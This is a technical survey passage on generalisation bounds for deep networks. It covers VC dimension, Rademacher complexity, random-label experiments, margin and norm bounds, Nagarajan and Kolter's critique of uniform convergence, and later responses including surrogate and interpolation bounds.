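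Vovk's other objection concerns the assumption of random splits. This assumption requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. That is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Bottou gives the example of a sample of numbers that all come from a bell curve around x or all from one around y, with equal probability. The expected average is halfway between x and y, but even a very large sample will have an average close to x or to y.

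Data collection can work in the same way if some uncontrolled circumstance affects the whole dataset. Random splits of that dataset would then show a small gap between training and test error, and a bound for random splits would describe that gap correctly. But neither would indicate the error on data collected under other circumstances. The i.i.d. assumption behind the VC bound excludes this case, although Bottou considers it realistic.

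### Effective VC dimension

Another way to account for what training can do is to keep the VC formula and replace d with a measured value. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun described such a method in *Measuring the VC-dimension of a learning machine* (1994). They measured the largest difference that a machine could produce between its error rates on two datasets, repeated this for datasets of different sizes, and found the value of d for which a theoretical curve best fitted the measurements. They experimented on linear classifiers.

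In the same year Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik wrote *On the effective VC dimension*, a technical report on a capacity measure that depends on the data and the algorithm. Bottou, LeCun and Vapnik wrote another in 1999. Bottou traces his chapter to discussions at AT&T Labs in the mid-1990s, and says that Vorontsov and Vovk revived his interest at a meeting in Paphos. By then he was counting and grouping error patterns instead of looking for an equivalent VC dimension d.

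His results show why a single effective dimension is hard to interpret. On 1,000 examples, a class of VC dimension 1 can produce up to 1,001 patterns, and a class of dimension 3 up to about 1.7 × 10^8. The count that matches the measured gap is 62, which would require a dimension below 1, the dimension of a single threshold on a line. Yet LeNet5 produced 18,000 different patterns in 18,000 runs, far more than a threshold could. A value of d fitted to its gap would be low mainly because the patterns share most of their mistakes, and the VC dimension does not measure that overlap.

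## Deep networks: VC dimension, random labels and weight norms

For modern networks the VC term is usually at its maximum of about 1.18, and experiments show that such networks can fit random labels. Many researchers have therefore looked for a complexity measure based on the size of a network's weights instead of their number.

### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

Most modern networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds an offset to a weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest VC dimension among ReLU networks with L layers and W adjustable weights, including offsets, is at least of order WL log(W/L) and at most of order WL log W. Practical networks have far fewer layers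 than weights, so for them the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels. In the construction behind the lower limit, each of n weights is a number with k binary digits, and each digit is the label of one point. The first layer selects the weight that holds the label of the current input, and the later layers read out the right digit. Such a network can give any labels to nk points. Reading more digits takes more layers, which is why L appears in the formula. In networks whose units have only a fixed set of output values, the VC dimension is at most of order W log W, whatever the depth.

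In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. One of them has 2,352 inputs (28 × 28 pixels in three colours) and three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs. With a single output, for a yes-or-no question such as whether the image shows an animal, it would have 1,730,561 weights in four layers. Its VC dimension would then be at most 116 million, according to the upper bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, including its constants.

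Their lower limit applies only to specially built networks, so this classifier needs a separate argument. Suppose 799,680 points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than 2,352 of them. However the points are labelled, one of the two labels goes to at most half of them, or 399,840. Then 170 hyperplanes are enough to pass through all the points with this rarer label and miss all the others. Three ReLUs can form a narrow ridge that has height 1 on a hyperplane and falls to 0 a short distance away, so the first hidden layer can form all 170 ridges with 510 of its 512 units. The ridges sum to at least 1 at every point with the rarer label and to 0 at every other point. The remaining layers only have to pass this sum on, and the output compares it with one half.

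The VC dimension is therefore between 0.8 million and 116 million, compared with 50,000 training images. Even the lower figure is 16 times the number of images, so the VC term is at its maximum. Bringing it below 1 would take at least 2.2 million images. Dziugaite and Roy remark that a much smaller network, with 72 hidden units, is large enough to make VC bounds vacuous on MNIST.

The VC dimension also grows with network size, while test error can fall. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Networks with 128 hidden units already made no training errors, but test error continued to fall in far larger networks, even without regularisation. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) raises the same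 objection to every complexity measure based on the number of parameters.

### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. Because the new labels have nothing to do with the images, a network can fit them only by memorising. Training still succeeded and took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels, though Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down substantially.

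The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. "Regularised" means trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the small Inception network with batch normalisation and for AlexNet, it also means training on randomly cropped images. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, and batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels, regularised | Test error, true labels, unregularised | Training error, random labels |
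|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 10.95% | 14.25% | 0% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 17.00% | 18.00% | 0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 18.78% | 23.93% | 0.18% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 46.65% | 47.61% | 0% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 49.61% | 49.49% | 0.66% |

After training on random labels, every network had a test error of about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks also fit images made of random pixels, and began to converge sooner on those than on real images with random labels, possibly because random images are further apart than photographs of similar objects.

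On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the larger Inception V3 network reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels. Adding weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised this only to 8.8%. On the true labels, test error was 22.2% with all regularisers and 40.2% with none. Guessing would give 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

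### Rademacher complexity

The experiment comes close to measuring a standard alternative to the VC dimension. Suppose that the labels are +1 and −1, and replace the labels of the training inputs x₁, …, x_m with fair coin flips σ₁, …, σ_m. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H is

R(H) = E [ max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σ_m h(x_m)) / m ]

where E is the average over the coin flips. The quantity inside the brackets is 1 minus twice the fraction of coin flips that the best classifier gets wrong. A class with only one classifier has a complexity of 0, and a class that can fit every labelling of the inputs has a complexity of 1. For thresholds on 100 points of a line it is 0.15, since the best threshold matches 57.5% of the coin flips on average.

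For these classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

Unlike the growth function, Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs rather than the worst possible ones. It also avoids the union bound over labellings, but it still covers every classifier in the class.

A single random labelling gives a good estimate of the Rademacher complexity R(H). Changing one coin flip changes the best average by at most 2/m, so with 50,000 images the estimate is within about 0.012 of R(H) with 95% confidence. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues report the same observations on related two-class problems. They therefore expect R(H) to be close to 1 for many networks, which makes the bound vacuous.

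### The argument from random labels

The argument has four steps:

1. The class of networks contains members that fit random labels.
2. Any complexity term that depends only on the class and the training inputs must therefore be close to its maximum.
3. Networks from the same class have a low test error after training on the true labels.
4. A bound with such a complexity term therefore cannot explain their low test error.

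Training produced networks that fit random labels, which shows directly that the class can fit them. The fit on ImageNet was not perfect, but Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for random labels. They also proved a general result, because experiments can try only a few labellings. A network with one hidden layer and 2m + n weights can fit any labels on any m distinct inputs with n coordinates.

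Their construction projects the inputs onto m different positions on a line and adds one ReLU for each position. Each ReLU is 0 until just before its position, then rises. Going from left to right, one can choose each ReLU's weight to give the right output at its position without changing the output at any earlier one. For CIFAR-10 this takes only 102,352 weights, although the hidden layer, with 50,000 units, is much wider than those in the experiments.

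The experiment also limits how small the complexity term can be if it depends only on the class and the images. Such a term has the same value for true and random labels. The bound must hold for random labels too, where the small Inception network has a gap of 0.90, so the term is at least 0.90 unless the sample is one of the rare ones on which the bound may fail. With the true labels and no regularisation the gap is 0.14, so any bound of this kind is at least six times the measured gap.

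The experiment is weaker evidence of looseness for other networks. The network with three hidden layers of 512 units has a gap of 0.48 on the true labels, so a complexity term of 0.90 would be less than twice the gap. For Inception V3 without regularisation, the gap is 0.95 with random labels and 0.40 with true ones, a ratio of 2.4. The argument therefore depends on the premise that test error is low, which is much more accurate for convolutional networks with good test results than for the fully connected ones.

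Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a learning algorithm's losses. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm alone, so it has the same value whether the labels are true or random.

Even if training reaches only a small part of the class, that part includes the networks that memorised random labels, because they came from the same training procedure with the same settings. Excluding them requires defining the smaller class using the labels or the trained network. This approach is legitimate, and Bottou's count of error patterns is an example, but the resulting bound no longer depends only on the class and the inputs.

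With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fit random labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge on them. Weight decay may therefore exclude the memorising solutions for AlexNet, and the random-label argument does not rule out a label-independent bound for the smaller class that remains. But this exclusion can explain little of AlexNet's performance, because its test error on the true labels, without random cropping, was 22.6% with weight decay and 23.9% without it.

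### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that neither VC dimension nor Rademacher complexity explains these results, but denies that the results require new theory or are peculiar to neural networks. He quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that it was "now common practice for Bayesians" to fit models with more parameters than examples. In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved a bound for networks of smooth units that depends on the size of the weights and not on the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues later added evidence that standard image classifiers easily memorise random labels under ordinary training.

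Wilson reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. It fits every training label even when many are random, and its test error rises steadily with the share of random labels. He gets similar behaviour from a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but it uses high-degree terms only when the data require them. Wilson calls this preference for simple solutions, which does not exclude complicated ones, a soft inductive bias.

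Zhang and colleagues had already found something similar in models simpler than deep networks. They fitted the MNIST training labels exactly by solving one system of linear equations, with no regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2%.

One bound that Wilson recommends is a small change to the union bound. With M candidate classifiers, the version in the first section gives each one an equal share, δ/M, of the allowed probability of failure. Suppose instead that every classifier h in a countable class has a weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, and that the weights add up to at most 1. Giving h the share δP(h) leads to

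true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The size of the class no longer appears in the bound. If P(h) is 2^(−b) for a classifier h that a b-bit program can describe, the complexity term is small whenever training returns a classifier with a short description.

This bound gives different results for true and random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and the weights P(h) have to be shared among all of them. For almost every random labelling, ln(1/P(h)) is at least about 50,000 × ln 10, or 115,000, for any classifier that fits it exactly. The complexity term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. With the true labels, the term can be much smaller. It is 0.5 for a classifier that can be described in about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, but the network with three hidden layers takes up 6.9 megabytes when stored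 in the usual way, at 32 bits per parameter.

Wilson's case therefore depends on whether trained networks can be compressed that far. He cites non-vacuous bounds of this kind for large networks. But the bound does not explain why training produces compressible networks. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

### Margins in boosting

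The VC bound had earlier conflicted with experiments on boosting, a method that builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adding one rule per round. The VC dimension of the vote grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the VC term grows too. In experiments, however, test error often kept falling even after training error reached zero.

In 1998 Robert Schapire and colleagues offered margins as the explanation. The margin of a training example is the weight of the votes for its correct label minus the weight of the votes for the wrong one. Further rounds of boosting can increase the margins after the training error has reached zero. A margin bound replaces the training error with the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most some threshold γ, and its complexity term shrinks as γ grows. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized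 margin bounds for neural networks*, note that margin bounds for boosting stay flat or fall as the number of rounds increases.

The same idea has been applied to deep networks. A network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

### A bound from margins and weight norms

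For a ReLU network with L layers, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is, up to constants and logarithms,

true error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + B·R/(γ√m) + √( ln(1/δ)/m )

R = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

The factors have the following meanings.

- B is the typical length of an input, treated as a vector. For images, it is the square root of the average sum of squared pixel values.
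- s_i is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The product of these norms limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input.
- b_i is the distance between layer i's weights and a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero. It is the sum, over the units in the layer, of the length of each unit's difference from the reference.
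- γ is the margin threshold. Raising it shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as errors.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that a bound dividing by the margin would not be valid without the norms. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every score and every margin but leaves the predictions the same. It also doubles the product of spectral norms, so R/γ does not change.

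The number of weights appears only inside a logarithm, but a network's size can still affect the bound through the norms. Suppose the reference is zero and, within each layer of the network with three hidden layers of 512 units, all units have weight vectors of the same length. Then b_i/s_i is at least √512 for each hidden layer and √10 for the output layer, so R is at least 134 times the product of the spectral norms. If the images have length B and the network has no offsets, no margin can exceed √2 · B times the same product. With 50,000 images, B·R/(γ√m) is therefore at least 134/(√2 × 224), or 0.42, before the constants and logarithms. Real margins are much smaller than this maximum because no image is stretched as much as possible in every layer at once.

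Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the bound to compare networks rather than to calculate a limit on the error. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels and closely followed the generalisation gap, but it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

They also plotted the distribution of margins after dividing each by R and the size of the inputs. On this scale, the margins for true labels were clearly larger than those for random ones, while the raw margins looked similar. Margins on MNIST, an easier task, were larger still. The bound therefore distinguishes true from random labels, which the VC bound cannot do. But on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in a hundred classes, the normalised margins were no larger than on CIFAR-10 with random labels.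 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky considered this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100.

### Measured values of norm bounds

Neyshabur and colleagues calculated several norm bounds, including all constants and logarithms, for trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 32,768 units. They wrote each bound as √(C/m), where C measures capacity, and compared the values of C. The older norm-based measures first fell as the networks grew, then rose significantly, although test error kept falling.

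They then derived a bound that falls as networks grow. With c classes, h hidden units, hidden weights U and output weights V, its complexity term is, up to constants and logarithms,

√c · ‖V‖ · (‖U − U₀‖ + ‖U₀‖₂) · B / (γ√m) + √(h/m)

Here U₀ is the random starting value of the hidden weights, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. The term contains U − U₀, the change in the hidden weights during training, because this change shrinks as the network grows, while the total size of the weights increases, mainly because of their random starting values. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky instead adds up the distances for individual units, which can make that part of the bound larger by a factor of √h.

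The new measure was the only one that decreased with network size throughout the comparison, and above 1,024 hidden units it was smaller than the VC dimension. But its values were much larger than the number of training examples, so the bound was vacuous. A CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 hidden units has about 3.1 million weights in its hidden layer. If C is about that size where the two measures cross, √(C/m) is about 8. With 32,768 hidden units, the last term of the formula, √(h/m), is already 0.81 before constants and logarithms.

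A better proof could not remove the main term. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that, for some sets of inputs, the Rademacher complexity of networks with these weight limits is as large as this term, apart from the factor 1/γ. A tighter bound would have to use other properties of the data or of the trained network.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, report that earlier norm and margin bounds, including that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, give worse results than counting parameters. They trace part of the looseness to the product of spectral norms, which assumes that every later layer amplifies a disturbance as much as possible. To test this, they added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% of the size of that input, and its effect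 shrank rapidly through the later layers.

Because trained networks dampen noise, Arora and colleagues could replace the networks' layers with simpler ones that have fewer parameters. If the simplified network has q parameters, each with r possible values, its complexity term is of order √(q ln r / m) for m training examples. This term was orders of magnitude smaller than the earlier bounds, and smaller than one based on the original number of parameters. However, the guarantee applies to the simplified network, not the original.

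Norm bounds can also grow with the number of training examples, m, as *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) reports.

In a restricted setting, a bound can be much closer to the measured error. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, derived a bound that doesn't depend on the VC dimension and agreed with the test error on MNIST to within 22% on average. Their result holds only when the number of training examples is at most the number of input coordinates, which is 784 for MNIST. They construct the networks directly, without gradient descent, and the bound depends on the geometry of the test set as well as the training set.

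### Do the measures track the gap?

A norm measure with values far above 1 could still be useful if it rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Two large 2020 studies, by Yiding Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues, tested many measures by changing training settings and comparing the changes in each measure with the changes in the networks' performance. According to Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, these comparisons showed that no single measure explains generalisation under every change. They add that such studies often check only whether the measure and the gap move in the same direction, which can hide large swings in the measure.

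They argue that many measures calculated from trained weights are fragile, meaning small changes in training change the measure greatly but hardly affect the test error. One example is the path norm, a well-regarded measure that multiplies the squared weights along every path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. They calculated it for ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

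With one common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training data grew. With another, Adam, at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. The test error barely changed between these setups. The learning rate also determined whether the path norm rose or fell as the share of randomised labels increased.

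To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random starting points. They looked at pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The table shows the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair, based on the median over the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

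| Measure | Typical factor between runs with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| A PAC-Bayes measure based on the size of the weights | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 3 × 10^28 |

The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky includes the product of the layers' spectral norms as a factor. This product varies so much because differences in the norms multiply across layers. On CIFAR-10, it was only about 38 for the shallowest of the three architectures.

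A measure can be stable between runs and still be useless. The number of parameters, for example, is the same in every run of a given network, but it doesn't depend on the data. The PAC-Bayes measure in the table has a similar weakness. It gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on these datasets are very different. Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that Louis and one other researcher proposed in the paper with the seven requirements described earlier. It is based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly, but by design it cannot reflect the choice of optimiser.

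Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser when different optimisers lead to different functions, so they also constructed a case in which the function does not change. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged. For such networks, they proved that training with a fixed learning rate produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate, if the weight decay is adjusted to match. The weights grow exponentially in the second case. In experiments on MNIST, the test error stayed near 10% while the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures increased by many orders of magnitude.

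## Whether any uniform-convergence bound can be tight for deep networks

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that norm bounds that are already far too large can rise further as the training set grows, even while the test error falls. They also constructed learning problems in which every two-sided uniform-convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even if it covers only the classifiers that training produces. Their theorem does not settle the question for networks trained on real images, and later work avoided some of its premises.

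### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on 128 to 32,768 MNIST images, using a batch size of 1. They stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, which made networks trained on different amounts of data comparable. They then calculated two norm bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors, including the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky from the previous section.

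As the training set size m grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), while both bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Over a 256-fold increase in m, the error fell by a factor of about 11 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least 43. The bounds rose because they divide a product of weight norms by √m, and that product grew faster than √m. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like m^0.4.

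Measuring the distance from a different reference point would not help, because networks trained from the same starting weights on two independent samples also ended up further apart when the samples were larger. A larger margin threshold did not remove the growth with sample size either.

Nagarajan and Kolter report in their appendix that the size of the effect depends on the training settings. The bounds grew like m^0.94 with 128 units per layer and like m^0.79 with 2,000. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell like m^(−0.23), more slowly than the test error, which fell like m^(−0.44). In a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the part of the bounds that depends on norms barely changed as m grew. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, reducing the batch size lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. The complexity term in the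 VC bound, by contrast, never increases with m.

### The smallest class that still covers the algorithm

One response to loose bounds is to remove classifiers that training never selects. Nagarajan and Kolter took this as far as it can go. Discard a fraction δ of all possible training samples, and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the remaining ones. Write h(S) for the classifier returned on sample S. The tightest two-sided bound is then the largest value of

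| true error of h(S) − error of h(S) on T |

over all pairs of remaining samples S and T. Removing any more classifiers would leave some of the algorithm's own outputs without a guarantee. S and T can be different samples, so the bound also has to cover a classifier's error on samples that did not produce it.

### The linear classifier and its bad datasets

The main example is a linear classifier with more weights than training examples.

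1. **The data.** The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few coordinates of the input carry the signal 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. Another D coordinates are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D.
2. **Training.** The weights start at zero, and gradient descent takes one step for each example to increase y times the output. The signal weights become 2m·u. The noise weights become the sum of all the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
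3. **New examples.** The signal contributes 4 to y times the output, and a positive total means a correct answer. The noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). If D is 1,000 times m, this is about 1, and the true error is about 0.00004.
4. **Training examples.** Each example's own noise vector is part of the noise weights, and its product with itself is about 32. The total is about 4 + 32 = 36, so there are no training errors.
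5. **The bad dataset.** Take the training sample and reverse the sign of every noise vector, leaving the signals and labels alone. The total for each example becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

Noise vectors with reversed signs are exactly as likely as the originals, so the bad dataset is as likely to be drawn as the real training sample. Discarding a fraction δ of samples therefore cannot remove all the bad datasets. For a randomly drawn sample, each of these events has a probability of at most δ: the sample is discarded, its bad counterpart is discarded, the classifier's true error exceeds a small number ε, or the classifier labels some of the bad dataset correctly. If δ is below 1/4, at least one sample avoids all four. Its classifier has a true error of at most ε and an error of 1 on a dataset that the bound must cover, so the two-sided bound is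 at least 1 − ε.

With D equal to 1,000m, the bound is above 0.999 even though every classifier in the class has a tiny true error. The worst case here is a good classifier paired with the one kind of sample on which it has a high error, whereas in earlier sections it was a classifier that fits the training data but fails on new data. Bounds that give a different value for each classifier fail too, because nearly every classifier has its own dataset on which it performs badly.

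Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained it on m points, with m up to 65,536, and the test error fell like 1/√m. To make the bad dataset, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although the training procedure was not designed to cause this.

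### What the construction assumes

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie above the true error as well as below it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this restriction but point out that existing proof techniques bound the gap in both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

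In the linear example, the number of noise coordinates must also exceed m by at least a logarithmic factor, and their distribution must be symmetric. The effect in the ReLU network depended on the task. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test data and the would-be bad dataset perfectly.

Finally, the bound has to apply to the classifier as training returns it. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a non-vacuous bound, but no two-sided uniform-convergence bound can also cover the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out such a bound working for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

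They conjecture that deep networks behave like the linear example, with a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many microscopic fluctuations that depend on the training sample. Some later papers attribute a stronger result to them. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) says they proved that any uniform bound over a set of models fixed before seeing the data must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. They proved this kind of failure only in particular settings, and for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues made the argument about memorising random labels, whereas the class in the linear example contains only classifiers with a low true error.

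### Why one-sided bounds escape

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, conclude that the construction does not rule out one-sided bounds, which limit only how far true error can exceed training error. If every classifier in a class has a true error of at most ε, then true error minus training error is at most ε for every classifier on every sample.

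This one-sided bound is tight but circular, since proving it requires already knowing that the algorithm's classifiers have low true error. A useful one-sided bound would have to derive low true error from some other property of the classifiers, such as the size of their weights.

### Bounding a stand-in for the classifier

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, drop the requirement that the bound cover the learned classifier itself. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate Q, a second classifier that behaves much like the learned classifier h but depends less on the training sample. The generalisation gap of h is then the sum of three differences, each averaged over training samples:

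[true error of h − true error of Q] + [true error of Q − training error of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of h]

Only the middle difference needs a uniform-convergence bound.

Their example resembles the one with noise vectors. Each input is a string of bits, and its label is the majority bit. The learned classifier is wrong only on its training inputs with every bit flipped. With 1,000 training examples and 100-bit inputs, its true error is below 10^(−26). The flipped inputs form a bad dataset because the classifier gets all of them wrong, so the two-sided bound over the algorithm's outputs is almost 1.

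The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. It therefore misclassifies the opposite of a given training input with probability only about 2^(−k). Its average true error equals the learned classifier's, so the first difference is zero. The formula of Negrea and colleagues then bounds the learned classifier's expected gap at about 0.014 when 20 of the 100 bits are discarded, and at about 0.00001 when 30 are.

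Uniform convergence can contribute to a tight bound even where applying it directly fails. But in this example, the low true error already follows from the definition of the learner. To treat a trained network the same way, someone would have to find a surrogate and prove that its true and training errors are both close to the network's.

### Requiring zero training error

A classifier has a high error on its bad dataset, so restricting the bound to classifiers with zero error on the sample at hand excludes all such pairs of classifier and dataset. The zero-error form of the VC bound uses this old idea. Zhou and colleagues, and later Koehler and colleagues, tested whether the restriction could give tight results for linear regression.

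Zhou and colleagues study a regression problem, where labels are numbers and error is the average squared difference between predictions and labels. Each label depends on a few signal coordinates of the input plus random noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have an expected error below σ². The inputs also have a very large number of "junk" coordinates, which are unrelated to the label. The learner uses the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy training label exactly, yet its expected error approaches the minimum, σ², as the sample grows.

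Two-sided uniform convergence fails here. The largest gap between training and true error grows without limit over all predictors whose weight norm is no larger than the learned predictor's, and it is still at least 3σ² over only the algorithm's typical outputs. The proof reverses the signs of the junk coordinates. A predictor trained on the reversed sample fits the noise with the wrong sign on the original sample, so its error there is about 4σ², compared with a true error of σ².

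The result becomes exact when the class is restricted to predictors with zero training error. Zhou and colleagues considered all such predictors whose weights are at most α times as long as the shortest weights that fit the sample perfectly. They proved that the largest true error in this class approaches α²σ². For α = 1, this is the true error of the learned predictor, so the bound has no slack. If such a predictor has weights 10% longer than necessary, its true error is at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

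The constants matter in this setting because a bound of 2σ² would not show that the learner approaches the best possible error. An earlier general theorem implied a bound of the same form, but with a factor of 200,000 times the cube of a logarithm. In a 2019 talk, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin said that uniform bounds with tight enough constants did not exist and that there was "no reason they should exist".

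Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with normally distributed inputs in general. With high probability, every predictor that fits the sample exactly and has weights of length at most B satisfies

true error ≤ (1 + c) · B² · (average squared length of an input) / m

where c shrinks to zero as m grows. Their main theorem also covers other ways of measuring the size of the weights, such as the sum of their absolute values.

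The bound is tight only for large samples. The main theorem includes a constant that Koehler and colleagues show is at most 66. If the constant is 66 and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only above about 13,000 examples, where it still allows a factor of 2. The proof also assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, although Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why similar bounds should not hold much more widely.

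Bartlett and Long (2020) proved another negative result for the same kind of learner in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. No bound calculated from the learned predictor and the sample size alone can be tight for the excess error, the amount by which the true error exceeds the lowest possible one. Koehler and colleagues explain that their own bound is consistent with this result because it uses the fact that the training error is zero, and because it bounds the generalisation gap instead of the excess error. The bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out cannot use the zero training error or the amount of noise in the labels.

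### Bounds that are tight for every algorithm and distribution

These negative results concern particular kinds of bound in particular settings. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on any formula calculated from the training sample and the learned classifier, however it was derived.

A bound is uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is valid and lies within some small ε of the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. To show that a bound is not uniformly tight, it is enough to consider distributions whose labels come from some classifier in the class, because a bound that fails on these also fails on the wider set that includes noisy labels. A uniformly tight bound would accurately estimate the true error without any held-out data.

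Suppose the class has a large VC dimension d and the sample contains at most d/2 examples. The proof uses d shattered points, all equally likely, whose correct labels come from a classifier chosen at random. It compares two kinds of algorithm that make no training errors:

- One has a favourite classifier, fixed in advance, which it returns whenever that classifier fits the sample. If the favourite happens to be the correct classifier, the true error is 0.
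- The other picks at random from the classifiers that fit the sample. It guesses the labels of the points it has not seen, so its true error is at least about (d − m)/(2d).

In both cases, the sample and the returned classifier have the same joint probability distribution. A formula that uses only the sample and the classifier gives no way to distinguish the cases, so in at least one of them its result is often wrong by at least (d − m)/(4d). This minimum error is 1/8 when m = d/2, and 0.24 for the MNIST network from the first section, with d again set equal to the number of parameters.

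A formula that gives the right answer when the option the algorithm favours is correct must therefore fail for about half of the combinations in the second case. Gastpar and colleagues stress that the inputs need not be unusual and could be a fixed set of natural images, as long as nothing is assumed about how the labels relate to the images. But real tasks are learnable because of that relation. The theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset.

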